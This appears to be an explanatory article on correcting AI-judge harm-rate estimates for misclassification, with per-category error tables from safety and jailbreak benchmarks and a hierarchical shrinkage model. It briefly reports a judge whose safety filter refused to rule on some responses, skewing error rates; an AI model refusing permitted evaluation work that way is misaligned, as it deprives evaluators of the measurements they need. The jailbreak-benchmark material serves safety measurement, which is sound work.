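# Pooling an AI judge's error rates across harm categories and prompt domains with hierarchical models

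## How is a harm rate corrected for an AI judge's mistakes, and why cell by cell?

Developers estimate how often a language model gives harmful responses by testing it on thousands of prompts. This produces more responses than people can read, so an AI judge, which is a second language model or a classifier, labels each response harmful or not harmful. The judge makes mistakes, so experts label a small sample of the same responses, and the developers use these labels to measure the judge's error rates and correct the harm rate. Epidemiologists have used this method since the 1970s to correct single overall rates from imperfect medical tests. Correction is harder when developers want a separate harm rate for each kind of harm and each kind of prompt, because the judge may err more on some than on others, and there are too few expert labels to measure each error rate well separately. Hierarchical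 models address this shortage by estimating all the error rates together, so that each estimate rests partly on its own labels and partly on the rest.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium, has the typical layout. It tests eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The models received the prompts first as written and then reworked with jailbreak techniques, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The results cover eleven techniques. A panel of language models, calibrated with human labels, judged the responses. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the prompts were reworked.

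Each hazard in that benchmark is a harm category, the kind of harm a response could do. Each jailbreak technique is a prompt domain, the kind of prompt or setting a response comes from. Coding tasks, role-play and other languages are also prompt domains. A cell is one combination of a harm category and a prompt domain, so eleven hazards and eleven techniques make 121 cells. If a study divides its responses in only one way, such as by hazard or by language, each hazard or language is a cell.

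A decision can depend on a single cell. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. An error in one domain's rate can change a model's headline count of universal jailbreaks.

### From flag rate to harm rate

The harm rate is the share of responses that are truly harmful, with the expert's verdict taken as the truth. The flag rate is the share that the judge flags. It depends on the harm rate, the judge's sensitivity (the share of truly harmful responses that it flags) and its specificity (the share of truly harmless responses that it leaves unflagged). The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

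Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a judge of safety violations at Meta and its results on 1,000 responses with known labels:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| Truly harmless | 133 | 784 | 917 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is 63/83, or 0.76, and its specificity is 784/917, or 0.855. The true harm rate is 8.3%, but the judge flags 19.6% of responses because even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all responses are harmless.

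Published error rates do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a test of safety across languages and tenses, reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its judge on 270 expert-labelled responses. Both rates are shares of all 270 responses (26 misses and 10 false alarms). The paper's other figures imply roughly 195 harmful and 75 harmless responses, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Using 3.7% in the correction below would overstate specificity by nearly ten points.

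Flags come from two places. Harmful responses make up a share of the total equal to the harm rate, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless responses make up the remainder, and the judge flags a fraction of those equal to its false-positive rate. Adding the two gives the misclassification equation:

flag rate = harm rate × sensitivity + (1 − harm rate) × (1 − specificity)

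The share of responses a judge flags is a straight-line function of the true harm rate. The intercept is the false-positive rate, so the Meta judge would flag 14.5% of the responses of a model that never gave a harmful one. The slope is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. As Collot and colleagues point out, the difference a judge finds between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. Their judge has a J of 0.61, so a true difference of ten points appears as about six.

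Solving the equation for the harm rate gives the estimator that W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

harm rate = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates and adds the condition that the judge must flag harmful responses more often than harmless ones. Otherwise J is zero or negative, and dividing by it is useless or misleading.

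Suppose the Meta judge labels the responses of two new models and flags 30% for the first and 16% for the second. The corrected harm rates are (0.30 − 0.145)/0.614 = 25.2% and (0.16 − 0.145)/0.614 = 2.4%. The 14-point gap in flag rates becomes a gap of almost 23 points in the corrected rates. The second corrected rate is also very sensitive to small changes in the judge's estimated specificity. Rounding sensitivity to 0.76 and specificity to 0.85 lowers it from 2.4% to 1.6%, a drop of about a third that comes almost entirely from the half-point change in specificity.

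The correction generally matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two criticisms of a scientific paper match, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where the raw rate was around 20%, the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. At a raw rate of 5%, which is closer to typical harm rates, the same formula gives 2.1%.

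### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first circulated in 2025 and accepted at the ICML conference in 2026, brought the Rogan–Gladen estimator to AI judges together with a confidence interval that Lang and Reiczigel had worked out for disease prevalence. Their examples concern correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the algebra is the same. Write h for the corrected harm rate, f for the flag rate among n judged responses, Se and Sp for the estimated sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless responses with expert labels. The approximate variance of h is

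[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + h² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term is the sampling error of the flag rate, which a developer can reduce almost to zero by running the judge on more responses. The other two are the sampling errors of specificity and sensitivity, which only more expert labels can reduce. All three are divided by J squared, so they are larger when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of expert labels, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when a judge makes no mistakes in a small sample.

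In their simulations, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 expert labels, the corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every true rate. An interval built on the raw judge scores almost never did. But the 200 labels were split evenly between the two kinds, which is hard to achieve when harm is rare.

The expert labels alone already yield an estimate, so the judge helps only if the corrected estimate has a smaller variance. Lee and colleagues derive the condition for this. At a harm rate of 4%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must have both at about 0.97 or higher, even with unlimited judged responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, met the condition for that task. Other estimators use the same labels more efficiently. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge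 Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference, which shifts the flag rate by the average gap between judge and expert labels, has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen. It still needs expert labels for the responses in question.

### Why one correction does not fit all cells

The simplest approach is to estimate one sensitivity and one specificity from all the expert labels and use them to correct every cell. This can hide differences between cells. For example, the judge might flag 8% of responses in each of two cells and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones, but have a sensitivity of 0.90 in the first cell and 0.50 in the second, perhaps because the second cell's prompts are in a language it handles poorly. The harm rates are then 0.05/0.87 = 5.7% and 0.05/0.47 = 10.6%. A shared sensitivity of 0.70 gives 7.5% for both, even though the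 second cell has nearly twice as much harm.

Differences in specificity cause similar errors. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and the same 8% flag rate, the corrected harm rate is 7.5% if the false-positive rate is 3% and 3.1% if it is 6%.

If the expert labels are a random sample of the whole benchmark, this problem doesn't bias the overall harm rate, because the misclassification equation holds for the total even when the judge's error rates vary between cells. But the shared correction is then right only for that mix of responses. It is wrong for a single cell, or for a new model whose harmful responses fall in other cells, when the judge's sensitivity there differs from the average.

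Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out how large the error can be when one correction is used for two models. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so a mismatch that is harmless with a good judge becomes serious with a weak one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's responses and 0.38 on the other's. In that subject, a shared correction gave, with high confidence, a negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler compared models, but the same algebra applies to any groups, including harm categories.

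Lee and colleagues' estimator assumes that the judge errs at the same rates in the labelled sample as in the responses to be corrected. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail, and list prompt type among the possible causes. As an extension, they suggest estimating the error rates and correcting the harm rate separately within each group, then combining the groups.

### Why forty separate corrections fail too

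Correcting each cell separately requires expert labels from every cell. A developer who can afford 2,000 labels for 40 cells has 50 per cell. At a harm rate of 4%, a typical cell's 50 labelled responses include 2 harmful and 48 harmless ones.

If the judge gets all 50 responses right, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.16 to 1, because only two of the responses are harmful. The interval for its false-positive rate, based on the other 48, runs from 0 to 7.4%. The upper end is above the harm rate itself, so every flag in the cell could be a false alarm. If the judge flags 4% of responses, the harm rate is 4% if the judge is perfect, 25% if its sensitivity is 0.16 and it raises no false alarms, and zero if its false-positive rate is 4%. Lee and colleagues' interval, calculated for this cell with unlimited judged responses, runs from 0 to about 9%, but it relies on a normal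 approximation that is hard to justify with only two harmful responses.

That is the typical cell, and many have less. By chance alone, about 5 of the 40 cells will contain no harmful labelled responses, so their sensitivity can't be estimated, and about 11 more will contain just one. Buying enough labels is rarely realistic. A judge would have to catch about 35 harmful responses without a miss to bring the lower limit for its sensitivity to 0.9. At a 4% harm rate, that takes around 900 labels per cell, or about 35,000 in total.

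Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, encountered this problem with real data, though in product recommendation rather than safety. An AI judge decided whether titles recommended by four language models existed in each of three catalogues, and Ravikumar corrected the rates separately for each catalogue. Only three of the labelled film titles were truly missing from the film catalogue. The corrected rates of invented film titles were below zero for three of the four models, and Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. A corrected rate is negative whenever the estimated false-positive rate exceeds the flag rate, and the raw rates for films were only 0.6% to 2.7%. Setting negative rates to zero makes them plausible but adds no information.

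### Labelling only what the judge flags

If experts spend their scarce time only on flagged responses, where most of the harm is, they can't tell how much harm the judge missed. In the Meta example, they would read 196 flagged responses and find 63 harmful ones. This gives the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, as 32%. Multiplying precision by the flag rate gives 6.3%, which is a lower bound on the harm rate because it counts only the harm the judge caught. The judge also missed 20 harmful responses among the 804 unflagged ones, which the experts didn't read, but the labels on the flagged responses would be the same if it had missed 200.

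A judge with high precision can therefore still miss harmful responses. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a precision of 94.4% and missed 26 of them. Precision can also differ between cells because it depends on the harm rate. If half the responses were harmful, the Meta judge would have a precision of 84% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report an extreme case in which the automated quality gate for a food and drink ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations. People who read all of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Experts assigned to the flagged conversations would have had nothing to read. The gate failed partly because it did not use the scores from its AI judge, whose comments often mentioned such defects. Whatever the cause, the harm rate cannot be estimated from a gate that never flags,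 because its J is zero and the estimator divides zero by zero.

A subtler version of the mistake is to select what the experts see using the tool being tested. In a first round of labelling, Ravikumar gave the annotator catalogue entries picked by the text matcher that the labels were meant to check. This hid the matcher's misses, so its estimated sensitivity was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it errs most. Ravikumar discarded those labels. To estimate sensitivity, experts must also read unflagged responses. In the Meta example, they would read about 40 of these for each missed harm they found.

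A developer with 40 cells and 2,000 labels can estimate the judge's error rates in three ways. No pooling estimates each cell's rates from that cell's labels alone. Complete pooling uses one sensitivity and one specificity for every cell. Partial pooling, which hierarchical models do, combines a cell's own labels with information from the other cells, using the data to decide how much weight each gets. The less the judge's true accuracy varies between cells, the closer the estimates should be to the common average.

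## How much does a judge's accuracy differ between harm categories and prompt domains?

Many validation studies publish only one pooled pair of error rates, which can't show how much a judge's accuracy varies between cells. Studies that report more detail show large differences between types of prompt and between the models under test. They also show differences between harm categories, but the samples for each category are small enough that chance could explain part of those differences.

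### One judge in five domains

The clearest counts by harm category come from Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Their judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully a response complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contains. It flags a response only if all three scores pass their thresholds. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses from four models. A second person also labelled a fifth of these, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80.

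The table gives the final counts. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, which suit proportions from small samples.

| Domain | Harmful responses missed | Miss rate | Harmless responses flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) | 0 of 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) | 5 of 66 | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) |
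| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) | 0 of 92 | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) | 1 of 85 | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) | 2 of 91 | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) |
| All | 58 of 246 | 23.6% (18.7–29.3) | 8 of 354 | 2.3% (1.1–4.4) |

Timm and colleagues also publish an earlier, preliminary version. After the first round of labelling, reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. In the preliminary table, biology, explosives and the radiological and nuclear domain all have miss rates of about 34%, and biology stands out only after the review. The first labeller also marked five of GPT-5.5's responses as harmful, all of which the judge had missed, but the reviewers decided that none of them was harmful. Because the reviewers rechecked only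 disagreements, they could remove errors from the judge's record but couldn't add any, so a harmful response that both the judge and the first labeller missed still counts as harmless.

### How much of the difference is noise

If all five domains had the same true miss rate, chance would produce differences at least as large as those in the final miss rates about 11% of the time (chi-squared statistic of 7.6 on 4 degrees of freedom). For the preliminary miss rates, the figure is 4.8%. Whether the domains differ significantly at the usual 5% level therefore depends on 18 disputed labels.

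The gap between biology and cyber has a p-value of about 0.1 after allowing for the ten possible pairs among the five domains. The gap looks more convincing when tested on its own, with a p-value of about 0.01, but this pair was chosen after seeing the data because its rates were the highest and lowest of the five.

The evidence on false alarms is somewhat stronger. Chemistry has 19% of the harmless responses but five of the eight false alarms. If the eight had fallen at random, chemistry would have had five or more of them about 0.7% of the time. Multiplying by five, because any of the five domains might have stood out, gives 3.5%. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, though it comes from only five responses.

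Observed rates nearly always spread more widely than true ones. Each observed rate is the true rate plus a sampling error, and because the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the variances add:

variance of observed rates ≈ variance of true rates + average sampling variance

If every domain had a true miss rate of 23.6%, samples of 42 to 60 harmful responses would produce rates that vary with a standard deviation of about 6.1 percentage points. The observed standard deviation is 8.3 points. Subtracting the squares gives an estimated spread in the true rates of √(8.3² − 6.1²), or about 5.6 points. This is roughly a third smaller than the observed spread, and the highest and lowest observed rates are the most likely to be exaggerated. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five domains, and a rough 95% interval runs from zero to more than 20 points.

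The test's p-value of 0.11 also doesn't show that the domains are alike. If the true spread were 5.6 points, a test with this many labels would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take around 280 harmful responses in each domain, more than five times as many as FAR.AI had.

### A sample chosen by the judge's own verdict

The labelled harmful responses were not a random sample of each domain's harmful responses, although these calculations treat them as one. All the harmful responses in the final labels came from 400 of the 600 responses. Those 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Timm and colleagues chose them so that the judge had flagged about half. The judge left 206 of them unflagged, and 58 of those were harmful. If the judge flags only 20% of responses in ordinary use, and the harmful shares of flagged and unflagged responses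 stay the same, its miss rate would be about 54% instead of 24%, because unflagged responses would make up more of the total.

The comparison between domains has the same problem. The labelled sample contains 39 or 40 flagged responses in every domain, nearly all of them harmful. A domain's miss rate in the table therefore depends mostly on how many of its unflagged responses were harmful. Biology had 20 harmful responses among its 40 unflagged ones, while cyber had 5, probably also among about 40. If the unflagged responses were split evenly between the five domains, chance would produce differences this large only about 0.3% of the time.

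The domains do differ, but the judge could be equally sensitive in both if biology had more harmful responses to miss. Suppose the judge flagged 50% of all biology responses and 20% of all cyber responses in the pool the sample came from. The same counts would then give it a sensitivity of 67% in both domains. An analyst would need each domain's flag rate in that pool to recover the true sensitivities.

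Differences in the judge's accuracy between domains could change the leaderboard's results. A jailbreak counts as universal in a domain if the judge finds that it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests, or 54 of 72. If the judge missed a third of the harmful responses in biology, it would count only about 48 successes for a jailbreak that worked on every request, and that jailbreak would reach the threshold less than one time in ten. In random testing, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. Their safeguards may be stronger there, but a less sensitive judge would produce the same result. The judge can't miss a third of the harmful responses for every jailbreak, because ten jailbreaks designed by an expert passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3.

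Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's misses don't affect their comparisons, because its miss rates were similar for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%). That supports comparing those two models, but not comparing domains.

### Larger differences between prompts and between tested models

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared three judges with human labels on 2,869 responses from models that read images as well as text. Eight annotators did the labelling, with two people on each response and a third to settle disagreements (kappa 0.75). The prompts covered ten harm categories, but the paper does not publish error rates for each category. It separates harmful requests from harmless requests on the same sensitive topics:

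| Judge | False-positive rate, harmful requests | False-positive rate, harmless requests | Miss rate, harmful requests | Miss rate, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.9% | 43.7% | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 31.1% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8% | 8.9% | 18.9% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 23.4% | 18.3% | 42.2% |

Youden's J for the majority vote falls from 0.72 on harmful requests to 0.34 on harmless ones. The 42.2% miss rate is based on 45 harmful responses, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 57%. That interval is too narrow, because the 45 responses came from only ten prompts and responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. The false-positive rate is more precise because it is based on about 1,390 harmless responses.

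Using error rates from one type of request to correct the harm rate for the other would give badly wrong results. The majority vote flagged 352 of the 1,435 responses to harmless requests, or 24.5%. Correcting that figure with the error rates for harmful requests gives a harm rate of 20%, whereas the annotators found 3.1%.

Accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the responses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, compares two judges with human labels for five models. It reports agreement, kappa and the false-positive rate rather than sensitivity, but together these imply the following counts, with 149 responses per model:

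| Tested model | Harmful responses | Caught by GPT judge | Caught by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 134 | 5 (4%) | 109 (81%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 13 (9%) | 114 (81%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 28 (26%) | 98 (91%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 93 (89%) | 79 (76%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 127 (92%) | 107 (78%) |

Chance cannot explain a range from 4% to 92%, but the way the audit was done might. The GPT judge flagged 27% of the DeepSeek model's first-attempt responses in *MultiBreak*'s main results, but only 5 of 149 (3%) in the audited sample. The paper also names GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, so the two sets of results may come from different judges. Llama Guard's sensitivity varied much less, but its false-positive rate still varied widely. It wrongly flagged 9 of 15 harmless responses from the DeepSeek model and 1 of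 41 from Llama.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has far more labels: 6,642, covering four judges, four tested models and five types of attack. Part of its analysis uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack, so accuracy there is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and J is twice the accuracy minus 1. On harmful requests with no added attack, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. J is therefore −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma, and the Rogan–Gladen correction fails for the negative value.

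These values are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. The annotators labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It therefore can't be used to estimate sensitivity or specificity for all responses, but it does show that a judge's accuracy on difficult cases depends on the combination of model and attack.

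*A Coin Flip for Safety* also finds that accuracy varies between harm categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, but it shows this only in a chart. It does give figures for individual requests: keeping the 41 of 100 that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of that gain must be noise, because the selection also favors requests that the judges got right by chance.

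### No common pattern across judges

Judges with nearly the same overall agreement can make opposite mistakes, so a developer can't assume that one judge's weak domains are also another's. Timm and colleagues' judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses and mostly erred by missing harm. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 responses. It missed only 3 of 186 harmful responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones.

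*AICompanionBench* (2026) ran 20 judge configurations on conversations between people and AI companions. The judges' false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, a much wider range than the one between domains in the FAR.AI table. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgements about human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another did the reverse. One judge's safety filter stopped it from ruling on some responses, disproportionately often when the response was bad. Excluding these refusals would distort the error rates most in the categories where the filter is most active.

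### Likely causes

Gaps in a judge's specialist knowledge might explain some of these differences, since a judge that can't follow a laboratory procedure may not recognise a dangerous one. Biology's high miss rate fits this explanation, but the way FAR.AI chose its sample could also have produced it. Cyber, another technical field, has the lowest miss rate. The FAR.AI labels are also poorly suited to testing the idea, because the labellers were not subject specialists. For technical requests, they were instructed to judge whether a response was specific enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was correct.

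The evidence partly supports explaining these differences by dual-use content, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Before the tests, outside specialists rated the harmfulness of FAR.AI's technical requests. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where procedures overlap with ordinary industrial and educational ones. In the tests, chemistry had the most false alarms, as this explanation predicts, but explosives had one in 85.

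Vague policy boundaries probably also reduce accuracy, although the evidence is indirect. In *MultiBreak*, two judges agreed 91% of the time on financial theft and economic crimes but only 22% of the time on unlicensed legal or governance advice, where it is harder to say what counts as harm. When two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong, but agreement does not show that either is right, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and usually mistaken. Human experts also find some boundaries difficult. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, where the judge's misses involved subtle forms of harm, the two experts' kappa was 0.69.

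There is more direct evidence that a judge's instructions affect its errors. One judge in *UDHRBench* made about twenty misses for every false alarm under one set of instructions, and about five when the prompt included worked examples. Tan and colleagues attribute the false alarms on harmless requests to sensitive vocabulary, and two of the three mistakes they print fit that explanation. But instructions may also explain part of what they found. The HarmBench judge is instructed to decide whether a response is an instance of the requested behaviour, and the StrongREJECT judge to assess how well the response helps the user reach the goal. A helpful answer to a harmless request satisfies much of either test. BeaverDam-7B receives only the question and the answer, and its false-positive rate did not rise. An experiment that gave all three judges the same instructions could separate the two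 explanations.

There is experimental evidence that a response's format and style affect judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Tested models differ in how they apologise, hedge and lay out their answers, which could explain some of the variation in judge accuracy between them. Format and style could also create differences between prompt domains, since a role-play response and a block of code look different even when they are equally harmful.

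The evidence on language is weaker. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) asked judges to rate the safety of users' queries as well as models' responses. The judges rated fewer than 10% of queries about violence as safe, but they rated most queries in a misuse category as safe. The results were similar when the queries were translated, though the percentages differed somewhat between languages. This comparison measures how consistent the judges are across languages, but measuring their sensitivity and specificity in each language would require expert labels in that language.

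## How does a hierarchical model share error rates between cells?

A hierarchical model treats each cell's sensitivity as a draw from a distribution shared by all cells, and does the same for specificity. Labels from every cell help estimate the shared distribution, which then improves the estimates for cells with few labels. Medical statisticians developed these models to combine small studies of the same diagnostic test. No published study appears to have fitted one to an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity across harm categories, so practical experience with them comes almost entirely from medicine.

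### The shrinkage formula

The simplest version handles one error rate at a time. Suppose experts found n harmful responses in a cell and the judge caught x of them. Across all cells, the average sensitivity is μ. The partially pooled estimate for the cell is

estimated sensitivity = (x + κμ) / (n + κ)

The number κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) sets how much weight the estimate gives to the other cells. The formula gives the same answer as adding κ imaginary harmful responses to the cell, of which the judge caught the average share, μ. If μ = 0.76 and κ = 20, the estimate is 17.2/22, or 0.78, for a judge that caught both of two harmful responses, and 0.69 for a judge that missed both. For a judge that caught 40 out of 40, the estimate is 0.92, because the 40 real labels outweigh the 20 imaginary ones.

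The formula comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Before using the cell's labels, the model assigns the judge's sensitivity in that cell a beta distribution with parameters κμ and κ(1 − μ). Each harmful response that the judge caught adds one to the first parameter, and each one it missed adds one to the second. The result is another beta distribution, whose mean is the estimate above. Nyaga, Arbyn and Aerts (2016), in *CopulaDTA*, a software guide for medical test studies, call the sum of the two parameters the distribution's certainty. For the initial distribution, that sum is κ.

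Rearranging the formula shows the compromise between the cell and the average:

estimated sensitivity = [n/(n + κ)] × (x/n) + [κ/(n + κ)] × μ

The cell's own rate gets half the weight when n equals κ. Lee and colleagues' rule of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure is the same formula with κ = 2 and μ = 0.5. Their rule fixes both values in advance, whereas a hierarchical model estimates them from the cells.

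The data determine κ through the differences between cells. If the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of τ, the beta distribution implies that

κ = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

The more the cells' error rates differ, the larger τ is and the smaller κ is, so each estimate stays closer to its cell's own rate and is pulled less toward the average. The analyst estimates τ by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance, as with FAR.AI's miss rates.

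### Shrinking FAR.AI's miss rates

The true miss rate across FAR.AI's five domains has a spread of 5.6 percentage points around an overall rate of 23.6%. The formula for sensitivities also works for miss rates, so κ is 0.236 × 0.764/0.056² − 1, or about 57. For biology, where Timm and colleagues' judge missed 20 of 60 harmful responses, the estimated miss rate is (20 + 57 × 0.236)/(60 + 57), or 28.6%.

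| Domain | Missed | Raw miss rate | Weight on own labels (κ = 57) | Shrunken miss rate (κ = 57) | Shrunken miss rate (κ = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% | 51% | 28.6% | 32.8% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% | 42% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% | 44% | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% | 48% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 46% | 23.3% | 23.0% |

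The gap between biology and cyber falls from 22 points to about 10. If the true spread is 5.6 points, shrinkage reduces the typical error of these estimates from about 6 points to about 4. This improvement is an average over domains, and the estimate for a domain whose true error rate is far from the others can get worse.

κ is the weak part of the calculation because five domains are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The rough 95% interval for the spread ran from zero to more than 20 points. If the spread is zero, κ is infinite and every domain gets 23.6%. If it is 20 points, κ is 3.5 and pooling barely changes the rates, as the last column shows.

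Shrinkage also can't remove the distortion that came from choosing FAR.AI's sample by the judge's own verdicts.

In the example of 40 cells and 2,000 labels, a typical cell has only two harmful labelled responses. If κ is 57, the cell's own labels would get 2/59 of the weight, or about 3%, so its estimated sensitivity would be close to the average of the other cells.

### The full model, line by line

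The beta version models sensitivity and specificity separately and leaves out the flags on unlabelled responses. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) set out a fuller model for estimating how many people in a California county had COVID-19 antibodies. It adapts easily to an AI judge, with cells replacing the medical studies.

In each cell, experts labeled m₁ responses harmful and m₀ harmless. The judge flagged x of the harmful ones and left z of the harmless ones unflagged. It also flagged F of N other responses that no expert has read. The unknowns are the cell's harm rate h and the judge's sensitivity Se and specificity Sp in that cell.

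| Line of the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x ~ Binomial(m₁, Se) | Each labelled harmful response has probability Se of a flag |
| z ~ Binomial(m₀, Sp) | Each labelled harmless response has probability Sp of escaping a flag |
| m₁ ~ Binomial(m₁ + m₀, h) | The share of harmful responses among the labelled ones reflects the harm rate |
| F ~ Binomial(N, h·Se + (1 − h)(1 − Sp)) | The flags on unlabelled responses follow the misclassification equation |
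| logit(Se) ~ Normal(μ_Se, σ_Se) | Sensitivities vary around their own average |
| logit(Sp) ~ Normal(μ_Sp, σ_Sp) | Specificities vary around their own average |
| logit(h) ~ Normal(μ_h, σ_h) | Harm rates vary around their own average |
| Hyperpriors on every μ and σ | What the analyst assumes about the averages and spreads before seeing the data |

The sign ~ means "has this distribution". A binomial distribution describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It converts a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value, so a normal distribution can describe it.

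The third line has no counterpart in Gelman and Carpenter's model. In their case, the test developers chose samples already known to be positive or negative, so the number of each can't be used to estimate how common infection is. When experts label a random sample of an AI's responses, their labels do help estimate the harm rate. The third line must be removed if the experts also label extra responses chosen because they look harmful.

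The first two lines also assume that the judge's verdict did not influence which responses the experts read. If it did, as in FAR.AI's sample, the analyst can treat the verdicts as given and the harm as unknown. If q is the cell's flag rate, a flagged response is harmful with probability h·Se/q, and an unflagged one with probability h(1 − Se)/(1 − q). The analyst then replaces the first three lines of the table with two binomial lines that use these probabilities, and can still estimate the cell's sensitivity if N is large enough to measure q.

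The model's binomial likelihoods treat all responses as independent, but responses to the same prompt are correlated. Unless the analyst adds a term for each prompt, the model's uncertainty intervals will be too narrow.

### Averages, spreads and hyperpriors

The between-cell spread σ is easiest to understand as a range of probabilities. Gelman and Carpenter note that if a typical sensitivity is 0.8 and σ is 1, about two thirds of sensitivities lie between 0.60 and 0.92. FAR.AI's spread of 5.6 percentage points corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.3.

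Their usual hyperprior for σ is a half-normal distribution with scale 1, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. It makes spreads much larger than 1 unlikely but still allows zero. In an accompanying notebook, *Seroprevalence and test characteristic meta-analysis*, Carpenter and Gelman (2020) advise against lognormal and inverse-gamma hyperpriors because those rule out a spread of zero, which is a real possibility.

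Developers should check that the hyperprior for the averages suits their judge before copying it. Gelman and Carpenter use a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on the log-odds scale, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 0.881 and 0.997. That range suits laboratory tests, but FAR.AI's judge caught only 76% of harmful responses, and other judges did far worse on some models' responses. The notebook also describes a hyperprior that makes every average between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is a safer starting point for an AI judge.

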